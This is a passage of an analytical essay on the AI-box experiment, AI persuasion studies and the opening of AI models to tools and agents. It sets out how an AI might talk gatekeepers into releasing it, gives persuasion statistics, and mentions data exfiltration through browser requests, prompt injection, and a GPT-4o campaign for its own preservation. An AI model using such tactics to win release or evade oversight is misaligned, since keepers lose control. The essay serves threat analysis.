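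But secrecy also means outsiders cannot rule out that a gatekeeper gave in for reasons that exist only in a game. Some gatekeepers wanted people to take the dangers of AI more seriously, and a famous escape would help with that. A person guarding a real AI would have no such reason to open the box. One reader suggested letting a trusted third party read each log and publicly answer a few questions about it, including whether the gatekeeper had given in for such a reason. Tuxedage came close to this by showing his logs to former opponents, though they belonged to the same community as the players.

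Some people doubt that the games took place at all. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game, one sceptic wondered whether a single person might have posted as both players. Another member, Arenamontanus, knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but agreed that somebody should run the experiment properly and publish it. Outright fraud now seems unlikely, since separate pairs of players have reported releases over more than twenty years and one pair has published its log.

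Even an honest gatekeeper might not care much about keeping the AI in the box. Finney was impressed by the first two results, but asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box. He suggested that people question each gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to propose it for his next game.

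The lack of real stakes could make players either more or less likely than a real gatekeeper to release the AI, though. A real gatekeeper would be more careful about risking human extinction than a player is about losing $10, but players also have no real patients to save. A player can also conclude that releasing the AI would be right within the story and still refuse in order to win. A real gatekeeper who reached that conclusion would have much less reason to refuse.

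A gatekeeper who wants only to win can type "no" for two hours, and the original rules allow even a single-letter reply to each message. Tuxedage banned this tactic in his version because he thought it was against the spirit of the game. The gatekeepers who lost had a certain way to win and didn't use it. Perhaps they felt that they owed their opponent a fair hearing, which is a weak reason to listen to a dangerous AI. But people who build an AI for its advice would have a stronger reason to listen, because ignoring everything it said would make it useless.

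*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* finds the results of the AI-box experiment suspect because Yudkowsky probably couldn't talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. It observes that guards don't seem to release prisoners voluntarily very often, even though prisoners are sometimes cleverer than their guards, have years to persuade them and badly want to get out.

Arenamontanus, who heard the same objection from a colleague, thought that prisons hold because a prisoner faces a system that checks its guards' decisions and punishes disloyalty. In the AI-box game, one gatekeeper has both the power and the right to open the box, and may not consult anybody. Laboratories could copy prisons, for example by giving the keys to people who never speak to the AI. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run them. The comparison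 with prisons is imperfect because a prisoner has only human powers of persuasion and can't plausibly offer to cure the guard's daughter.

### The claim that a single release refutes

"No words could persuade me to open the box" is a claim about every possible conversation, so one counterexample refutes it. If Russell and McFadzean believed this of themselves and released the AI voluntarily, they were wrong. Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but an anecdote is enough here, provided it is true.

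The games also weaken the usual grounds for the claim. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him. Alexei won, but he came close to losing a couple of times and concluded that his failure to imagine an argument had been a terrible way to estimate the odds. The same mistake would be more serious with a superintelligence, which could presumably find arguments that no human would think of.

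A release is weaker evidence about people who haven't played, since someone else might have held out against Yudkowsky, as Wallace did. It also doesn't show that a superintelligence would win more often than a human, unless whatever made the gatekeeper give in would also work outside a game. A more persuasive AI would be a greater danger to McFadzean if he gave in because he came to believe that release was right, but it might not be if he gave in because only $20 was at stake.

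Wins for the gatekeeper prove even less about real boxes. People who resist another human for two hours haven't shown that they could resist a much more capable AI for years. Datawitch thought that the AI player's handicaps made any win for that player at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could get out. That seems fair, provided the evidence is treated as weak.

The game tests only one of the six premises, that the AI can persuade someone to release it. Under the rules, the AI can offer a cure, because any cure the AI player announces is real, and it can conceal things, because the AI player decides what every inspection finds. The AI player wants to get out because the game requires it. The game ends when the AI is released, so nobody finds out whether the mistake of releasing it could have been corrected.

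SoundLogic's case suggests using a delay as a safeguard. After some thought, he no longer stood by his decision to release the AI. He described his willingness to release it as something more like a phase than a momentary lapse, since it had lasted quite a while. A phase is long enough for an irreversible release, but if the box had been set to open only when he repeated the decision a week later, he might have kept it shut. The game can't test this safeguard, because its rules let the AI player make the week pass by typing a sentence.

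## What studies of AI persuasion show

In Yudkowsky's game a human plays the AI, so every result depends on how persuasive that human is. Researchers have since tested real AI models on tens of thousands of people. Usually a model argues with someone in a text chat, and the researchers then measure the person's opinions or behavior. The participants aren't guarding a boxed AI, but the experiments have control groups, and some of the researchers checked months later whether people still held the opinion a model had talked them into.

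### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A fifth worked alone. The others chatted by text with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Accurate quiz takers and successful human persuaders could both earn bonuses, so the model was competing against people who had a reason to try.

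People who worked alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. This fell to 62 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer, and to 55 per cent when Claude did. Claude was also slightly better than humans at steering people towards right answers (82 per cent correct, against 78).

Jack Clark reported these results in his newsletter, *Import AI 414*, under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he was worried by the results. The heading overstates them. Claude lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as a human persuader did, but people still chose the right answer more often than not when Claude argued for a wrong one. In a follow-up experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive overall than the humans in the first experiment, though it was better at deceiving people.

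Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, as Clark noted. The lead started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each further question. Liu and colleagues found a clear decline only where Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

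This helps a gatekeeper whose AI lies often, but it helps much less against an AI like the one in Feynman's story, which never told its keepers a lie they could learn from.

### Political opinions and the supply of facts

Political questions leave more room for persuasion than quiz questions, which have right answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved their ratings about 12 points further than those of a control group. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

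The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction they moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

Personal information about listeners hardly helped the models persuade them. In debates run by Francesco Salvi and others, which Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-4, given personal data about its opponents, was more likely than a human to increase their agreement. But in the much larger British experiments, giving a model personal information added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Chalmers feared an AI that had worked out its observers' psychology, and Tegmark's Prometheus won Steve over with his dead wife's face, but these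 models persuaded people mainly by giving them information, which was much the same for everyone.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six AI models with 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models moved opinion by an average of about 12.9 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

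Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost by about four points. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. At that pace, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

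The limit reduced these models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent. Keepers could impose the same limit on a boxed AI, since they control the channel, but this would make the AI more tedious to use. A 5,000-word report on a tumour would take about two and a half hours to arrive.

Across the conditions in the experiment, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A gatekeeper listening to an AI explain a new theory of cancer would be in an even worse position, because neither the gatekeeper nor anyone else could check the theory quickly.

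In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the same people again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This supports a delay between deciding to release an AI and releasing it, the safeguard suggested by SoundLogic's change of heart. But a week might not be long enough, given how much of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The AI would also have to stay silent during the delay. People in the opinion experiments had an average of about four conversations, not all of them with an AI, whereas a gatekeeper may talk to the same AI every day.

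### Signatures and money

Moving a slider on a screen takes little effort, so the opinions people report that way may be a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, gave a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organization. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

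The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it collected, although with 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other they could easily have missed a moderate one. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still worked. Leading people from smaller commitments to larger ones got more signatures, and a mixture of all the techniques got the most. It is therefore unclear whether slowing the AI down, which weakens its effect on opinions by limiting the facts it can supply, would protect a gatekeeper against a request to act.

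The effect on signatures was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of gatekeepers, an AI would have more success with one who already half believes that patients are dying for no good reason than with one who is firmly against release.

The contest with experts also included a test with real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers added about 7p to the average gift, and the AI added about 21p.

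| What the AI tried to get people to do | Effect compared with the control group | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the wrong quiz answer | Correct answers fell from 70 to 55 per cent | Not measured |
| Change a political opinion (GPT-4o, March 2025) | About 12 points out of 100 | 36 to 42 per cent after a month, for GPT-4o in an earlier experiment |
| Change a political opinion (six models, 2025–26) | About 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
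| Sign a real petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures | Does not apply to a single act |
| Give away part of a £1 bonus | About 21p more | No detectable effect on a new gift after 4.5 months |

People risked or gave up little by doing any of these things. Nobody loses a job by signing a petition, and nobody had forbidden these people to sign. The money test comes closest to an offer of a cure, because people gave up their own money, though only pennies, to help sick or hungry strangers.

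### Warnings

A gatekeeper knows that the AI may be trying to get out. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether that kind of knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In their study, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their political views. Some were first shown a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no measurable further difference.

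Half is a lot for a few sentences, and a laboratory could train its gatekeepers for weeks. But warnings don't always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a model that flattered people and agreed with them. The more detailed labels changed what people thought of the model, but none made them less likely to follow its advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a shopping chatbot, and only 22 per cent of the shoppers it steered towards particular products noticed any bias. Another group got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels beside those products, but the researchers suspect that these shoppers noticed the labels without realizing that the chatbot's arguments were a sales pitch.

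The results may be mixed because Orchinik and Rand's models mostly argued against what people already believed, so a warned person knew what to resist. Someone who hears welcome advice has no opposing argument to resist. A warned gatekeeper may therefore cope well with a speech in favour of release but badly with an AI that has been agreeable and useful for a year.

### Whether the effects will grow

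A sceptic can read all this as reassuring. The effects are modest, most of them fade, and the effects on opinions seem to come simply from a model's ability to type more facts per minute than a person can. Bigger models aren't much more persuasive either. Across the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model that moved people 12 points would need roughly 30 million times as much computing power to move them 24.

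However, a different kind of training can raise persuasiveness with much less computing power. The same researchers built a second model that predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would change someone's mind most, and had the persuader send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, although the two were the same size and differed only in their later training. By the trend above, a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to get the same gain from size alone. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

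The sceptical explanation is also less comforting for a gatekeeper than for a voter. If facts are what persuade people, an AI that knows far more than its gatekeeper will have far more of them. A trend measured on models that argue about housing policy also can't show whether a superintelligence would find approaches that no human or current model has tried, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 1998.

The experiments also lag behind the technology. The newest models tested include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which prompted Clark's headline, was about two years old by late 2026. The published results are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do, but they don't show by how much.

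### An engineer and a campaign

In the experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people, but in 2022 a model persuaded someone without any such instruction. Google had asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, its conversational language model, used discriminatory language. As he talked to it, he came to suspect, and then believe, that it was sentient, and he told the public. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes this as persuasion that happened "inadvertently".

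Lemoine's is the closest recorded case to an AI winning over a gatekeeper. His conversations with LaMDA changed his mind on a question outside his professional assignment. He told Wired in June 2022 that LaMDA had asked him to get it a lawyer, and that he had invited one to his house to talk to it. His case fits the moral appeal that Brown described in 1998, in which an AI convinces people that it is a person. Lemoine published his beliefs about the model, but Google had not given him authority to release it, and it stayed at the company.

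The campaign to save GPT-4o involved far more people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users objected. It removed the model again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Fortune (2026) reported that supporters begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep it available. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) quoted a description of the retirement as the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset".

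Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28 per cent described it as irreplaceable. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that people also relied on the model for work, and that losing the choice turned their grievances into a protest.

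Most of the campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running the model or to explain itself. Wu found that 976 posts, or 3.5 per cent of those that made a demand, called for long-term preservation or independent use, which included making GPT-4o an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2026, eight months after the model's retirement, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's parameters but keep its training data and methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He compared this to sharing a dish without the recipe. It would be a full release, because OpenAI could never withdraw the model afterwards, whereas it could reverse the six-month restoration it had already granted.

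There is little evidence that GPT-4o took part in this on its own initiative. In August 2025, an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that many of the messages asking him to bring the model back were "clearly written by 4o", in posts reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). But people use chatbots to write all kinds of letters, and these users may simply have asked for help with theirs. Wu quotes a later post in which roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Thousands of posts were therefore defending a model that at least one OpenAI employee thought unsafe.

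*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes cases in which chatbots, probably GPT-4o in most cases, seem to have taken on a persona, formed a close and often romantic relationship with the user, and then started a project with them. Many of these projects spread short prompts, called seeds, meant to bring out more such personas. Users also carried the personas over to other models, often apparently at the AI's suggestion. Lopez infers which model was involved from circumstantial evidence, and a chatbot playing a role may have no aim beyond continuing the story. But in these cases, as in Lemoine's, people did things for an AI because it proposed them.

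GPT-4o's supporters behaved much like the grateful visitors in Feynman's story, although the AI had mostly given them good company and help with their work. An AI that had cured people's children would presumably have more supporters, and they would be harder to refuse.

### From thousands of strangers to one gatekeeper

A gatekeeper differs from the people in these experiments in ways that mostly make the gatekeeper harder to persuade. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a question about housing has broken no rule and may soon forget the matter, whereas a gatekeeper would have to take a specific action against explicit orders, with a great deal at stake. Gatekeepers also have colleagues, while people in the experiments talked to one persuader at a time, usually a stranger, with nobody there to argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI that is more persuasive than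 strangers may not be more persuasive than people the listener knows and trusts.

On the other hand, each of these conversations lasted only minutes, and the AI had nothing to offer. A small average effect can also hide a large change in how many people do something very unusual. If people's willingness to release an AI follows a bell curve, and only those more than four standard deviations above the average would release one, about one person in 32,000 would do so. If a conversation made everyone half a standard deviation more willing, the figure would rise to about one in 4,300, more than seven times as many. On a question that splits people evenly, the same shift would raise support from 50 to 69 per cent, about the size of the larger petition effect. Real willingness may not follow a bell curve that far out, and a warning might halve the shift, but very unusual behaviour would still increase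 by a much larger factor than support on an evenly split question.

The risk that an AI talks its way out of a box depends on how many people it can talk to. If it had one conversation with each of 20 gatekeepers of this kind, the chance that any of them gave in would still be less than 0.5 per cent. Repeated conversations would raise that chance, as in the earlier arithmetic. An AI that talked to a million people would find more than 200 willing to let it out, but they could do nothing for it if the keys were in a locked building. GPT-4o's supporters, however willing, could only ask OpenAI.

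## How AI models were opened to the public and connected to tools

GPT-4o's supporters could campaign for the model only because OpenAI had already made it available to hundreds of millions of people. Participants in the mailing-list debates of 1998 and 2001 had mostly pictured a sealed machine, with a few keepers deciding whether to open it. Between 2022 and 2026, companies gradually opened their models to the public and connected them to other software, announcing most of the steps on their own websites.

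### From a chat window to a computer of its own

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). OpenAI (2022) called it a free research preview, asked for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and warned that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that ChatGPT declined questions about current topics, citing a lack of internet access.

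The model was only partly boxed. It could only write text and couldn't look anything up, but anyone who opened an account could read what it wrote. It had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which Chalmers had warned would help an AI understand its observers.

OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the internet less than four months later. On 23 March 2023, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced a web browser, a tool for running programs, and links to outside services such as the grocery company Instacart. The announcement noted that a language model by itself can only produce text, and that to carry out any instructions in the text "you need another process". With plugins, software could carry out the instructions, as Alice did in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

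The first tools had strict limits. The browser could request web pages but not fill in forms, and programs ran behind a firewall with no internet access, a restriction OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff". Even a browser that only requests pages can send information out, because the address it requests can contain a message. OpenAI acknowledged that the browser's limit reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. Its testers had also found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

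OpenAI could switch off a plugin that caused trouble, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly online. The leak resembled the part of Feynman's story in which a system administrator walks off with a backup tape, except that LLaMA had not used gifts to win anyone over. That July, Meta itself published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence, and in August 2025 OpenAI published open-weight models too.

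On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a more general kind of access. Developers could now have Claude use ordinary software designed for people by looking at a screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Claude completed only 14.9 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, against 7.8 per cent for the next-best system. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, and said it was releasing the feature early to get their feedback.

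Anthropic published *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* a month later, on 25 November 2024. The protocol is a common standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and other programs. Without one, developers had to build a separate connection between each AI product and each data source, so ten products and 100 sources would need 1,000 connections. With a shared standard, each product and each source needs only one, or 110 in all. Anthropic described even the best models as "trapped behind information silos". Brian Atkins had proposed a building with no outside connection as a safety measure in 1998, but by 2024 developers saw isolation as a product defect.

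By 2025, companies were selling agents, models that use tools to pursue a task through many steps. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which worked on a virtual computer with a browser and a command line, and could read a user's Gmail if the user connected it. In October, OpenAI (2025) added other companies' apps to ChatGPT and released a kit for building agents. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), written by Sarah Friar in July 2026, describes a change from "asking" to "doing". Within OpenAI, she writes, agents working through its Codex product produced 99.8 per cent of the text its models generated each week.

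### A product launch reworked overnight

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user leaves. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI was rolling dots out gradually to some of its paying customers, so most ChatGPT users didn't have one.

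爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese summary of the announcements, gives the example of a manager who is preparing a product launch when a rival releases something similar after working hours. She phones her dot and asks it to rethink how to present the product and revise the launch materials. The new plan is ready when she gets to work the next morning.

The table shows how a dot might do this if she had connected it to her files and email. The last column shows how someone guarding a boxed AI in 2002 would probably have judged it.

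| What the dot does | Access it needs | Release, by the standards of 2002? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the manager's instructions | A conversation with one person | No |
| Reads reviews of the rival product | The web | Yes |
| Writes and runs a program to compare prices | A general-purpose computer with an internet connection | Yes |
| Rewrites the slides and the schedule | The company's files | Yes |
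| Emails the new slides to a printing firm | A channel to people who never agreed to guard an AI | Yes |
| Works until morning | Hours in which the manager isn't watching | No new access, but the gatekeeper has gone to bed |
| Asks before it spends money on a rush order | The manager's approval | No |

Yudkowsky's game had a narrower standard for losing. A gatekeeper who granted a restricted internet connection hadn't lost. A player who allowed only the web reviews could therefore still have won, though it would be hard to say that of one who had granted everything in the table.

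A dot's access is also less than the full release that worried people in 2002, because it is easier to take back. The dot runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can stop it, and the manager can disconnect her email. But some of the dot's effects are permanent, since nobody can recall an email after the printer has read it. OpenAI's ability to stop the dot also depends on somebody noticing a reason to do so.

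The manager's approval is what remains of the gatekeeper's role, and she is badly placed to fill it. She wants the slides and has no reason to see a request about a rush order as an escape attempt. She had also granted most of the access before the task began, when she connected her accounts. Tegmark's Steve likewise agreed to a few small things that seemed harmless, but Prometheus had to imitate his dead wife to persuade him, whereas being busy was enough to make the manager agree.

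Other routine tasks need similar access. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems as tasks for the agent. An agent that debugs a company's computers may need permission to change them, which is one of the last things a prudent keeper would once have let an AI do.

### More than a billion users

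ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Sam Altman's figures in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, or about one in seven people worldwide. Alphabet reported more than 650 million monthly users for Google's Gemini app in autumn 2025. The OpenAI and Gemini totals can't be added together, because many people use both companies' products and one figure is weekly while the other is monthly.

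Each of these people can act on what a model writes, and many can give it access to their own accounts, so AI companies no longer make every decision about access. Almost none of these people can release a model from OpenAI's or Google's servers, as a gatekeeper in the old sense could.

A company can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. How much this protects people depends partly on which models they can download. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability is already on thousands of private computers, withdrawing the closed one achieves little. If no such open-weight model exists yet, the company has to understand the danger and persuade every other developer to avoid it before one appears.

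### Why the companies opened the box

People at AI companies made most of these decisions, and outsiders had little formal say. Anthropic reported that the American and British government institutes for AI safety tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but Anthropic still decided whether to release it.

The most immediate reason to connect AI models to tools was that it made them more useful. OpenAI said in its plugin announcement that users had been asking for such tools since ChatGPT's launch, and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. An AI that can fill in a spreadsheet saves its user the tedium of copying text from a chat window. OpenAI has benefited in the same way. Friar reported to customers, as good news, that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to optimize the software that runs OpenAI's models, itself included, which cut the cost of running them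 by 20 per cent.

An AI company's revenue is closely tied to how useful its models are. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. In 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers and said that an advertising trial had reached over $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. Sales to organizations made up more than 40 per cent of revenue. Friar describes a cycle in which better models attract more users, who bring in revenue and feedback that the company uses to improve its models. A company that keeps its model in a box doesn't get this revenue or feedback.

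Competition also gave companies a reason not to wait. In 2022, DeepMind already had a chatbot that it hadn't released to the public, Sparrow, which could search the internet. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* says Altman pushed to launch ChatGPT to beat competitors and see how people used it, although some of his staff doubted it was ready. That account is second-hand, but the pressure was clear by 2026. CTV News reported that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had hoped because its rivals had grown stronger. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reported that when dots launched, OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion from investors and its competitor Anthropic had filed to sell shares on the stock market.

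Despite commercial pressure, OpenAI still made some cautious decisions about release. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before it unveiled dots. But while it held back the new model, it gave the existing GPT-6 Astra a computer, a browser and permission to work unattended. How dangerous an AI is depends on its access as well as its abilities, and delaying the new model did not limit what the existing one could access.

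### Learning by releasing

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for opening its models to the public, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system while it is still fairly weak, watches what goes wrong, and uses the lessons to make the next one safer. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its experience with earlier models had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards and substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. It asked users to report harmful answers they met in ordinary use, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits. When it introduced plugins, it said it was expanding access gradually so it could study the effects, including effects on society.

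Releasing a model to the public can reveal problems that its developers would miss. A few gatekeepers would never think of everything that a million strangers try in a week, and a model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave differently with a lonely teenager or a fraudster. Some dangers barely exist in a sealed box, such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that a model will read and obey them. Developers can test models on invented web pages, but real attackers have more imagination and stronger motives. It is also safer to find such problems while the models are too weak to do much damage.

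Iterative deployment depends on people being able to see a model's failures and correct them. According to the box argument, neither condition would hold for a superintelligence. A misaligned AI that understood its position would behave well during the early releases, and its developers would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Correcting failures is usually possible when the model runs on the developer's own servers, much less so when it is open-weight, and perhaps impossible when it is able to resist. Iterative deployment is therefore a reasonable way to handle the models of 2022, but it gets riskier as models improve, and nobody knows in advance which release will be the first to fail these conditions.

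A gradual release is meant to keep mistakes small, which is also harder when a model has many users. *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) summarizes a June 2025 essay in which Altman warned that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do a great deal of harm. If a hundred million people start using a model in the first few months, a mistake that is minor in each conversation can do a lot of harm in total before anyone has learned from it.

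Yudkowsky and Soares think the debate about boxed AI is out of date. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they recall sceptics telling them that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom, and that anyone building one would surely keep it in a box. That idea now "seems rather quaint", they write, because laboratories work hard to connect their AIs to the internet and let them run whatever programs they like. Companies earn more from an AI that can read a customer's email than from one that can't, and AIs already have far too many conversations for people to monitor. If one company held back, they argue, a more reckless one would get ahead.

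AI companies did open their models to the public and connect them to tools. OpenAI kept its browser from filling in forms and its programs from reaching the internet only until customers had more use for those abilities. Developers still test models in isolated environments, with mixed success, and a company could in principle connect its weaker models to everything while keeping a much stronger one sealed. But it might not, because it would have to withhold its best product from customers used to giving each new model their files and passwords, when rivals might be about to offer something similar.

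Friar's cycle supports the same conclusion, since revenue from one generation of connected models pays for the next. OpenAI could reverse any one of its steps, but reversing them all would mean giving up most of its business.

### People make the offer themselves

In the old scenario, the AI had to offer something as precious as a cure for cancer to get an internet connection. None of the announcements of ChatGPT, plugins, computer use or the Model Context Protocol mentions curing a disease. OpenAI's examples of what plugins might do include booking flights and ordering food, and in 2023 that kind of convenience was enough reason to connect the AI to the internet.

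People promise a cure for cancer on AI's behalf, and they usually ask for money, computing power or freedom from delay in return. The most careful version is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he lists the "elimination of most cancer" among the results. He thinks AI could cut both cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more. He also discusses mental illness and poverty. Chalmers had imagined an AI tempting its creators with much the same promises.

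Part of Amodei's case on cancer is that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by about 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent reduction would take nearly 150 years. He must therefore expect AI to do more than speed up the existing trend. He says that his list is not based on a rigorous method. He also admits that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, so a cancer cure may have a minimum development time.

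Amodei's definition of powerful AI matters more for the box argument than his forecast does. It includes internet access, control of a mouse and keyboard, and the ability to order materials and direct experiments, for days or weeks without supervision. He mentions that such an AI could just tell people which experiments to run, which a boxed AI could also do. But in his plan the AI is connected from the beginning, so it doesn't have to earn its freedom by curing anything, and the cure is a benefit of having built it. He treats unaligned AI as a separate subject, and writes that his company concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a good future.

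Altman gave a shorter version in *Abundant Intelligence*, a post in favour of building many more data centres, which he published on 23 September 2025 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman*, 2025). "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. He continued that with the same computing power, AI might instead work out how to tutor every student on earth, and since nobody wants to choose between the two, "let's go build". He hoped for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and said that more computing power was the key to more revenue.

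Hippke and Learned's alien AI offers its keepers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10 per cent more computing capacity. Altman's post proposes nearly the same trade, except that the AI isn't a party to it. The post's "maybe" is honest, but it also means that the claim can't be proved wrong, because if ten gigawatts produce no cure, someone can still say that twenty are needed.

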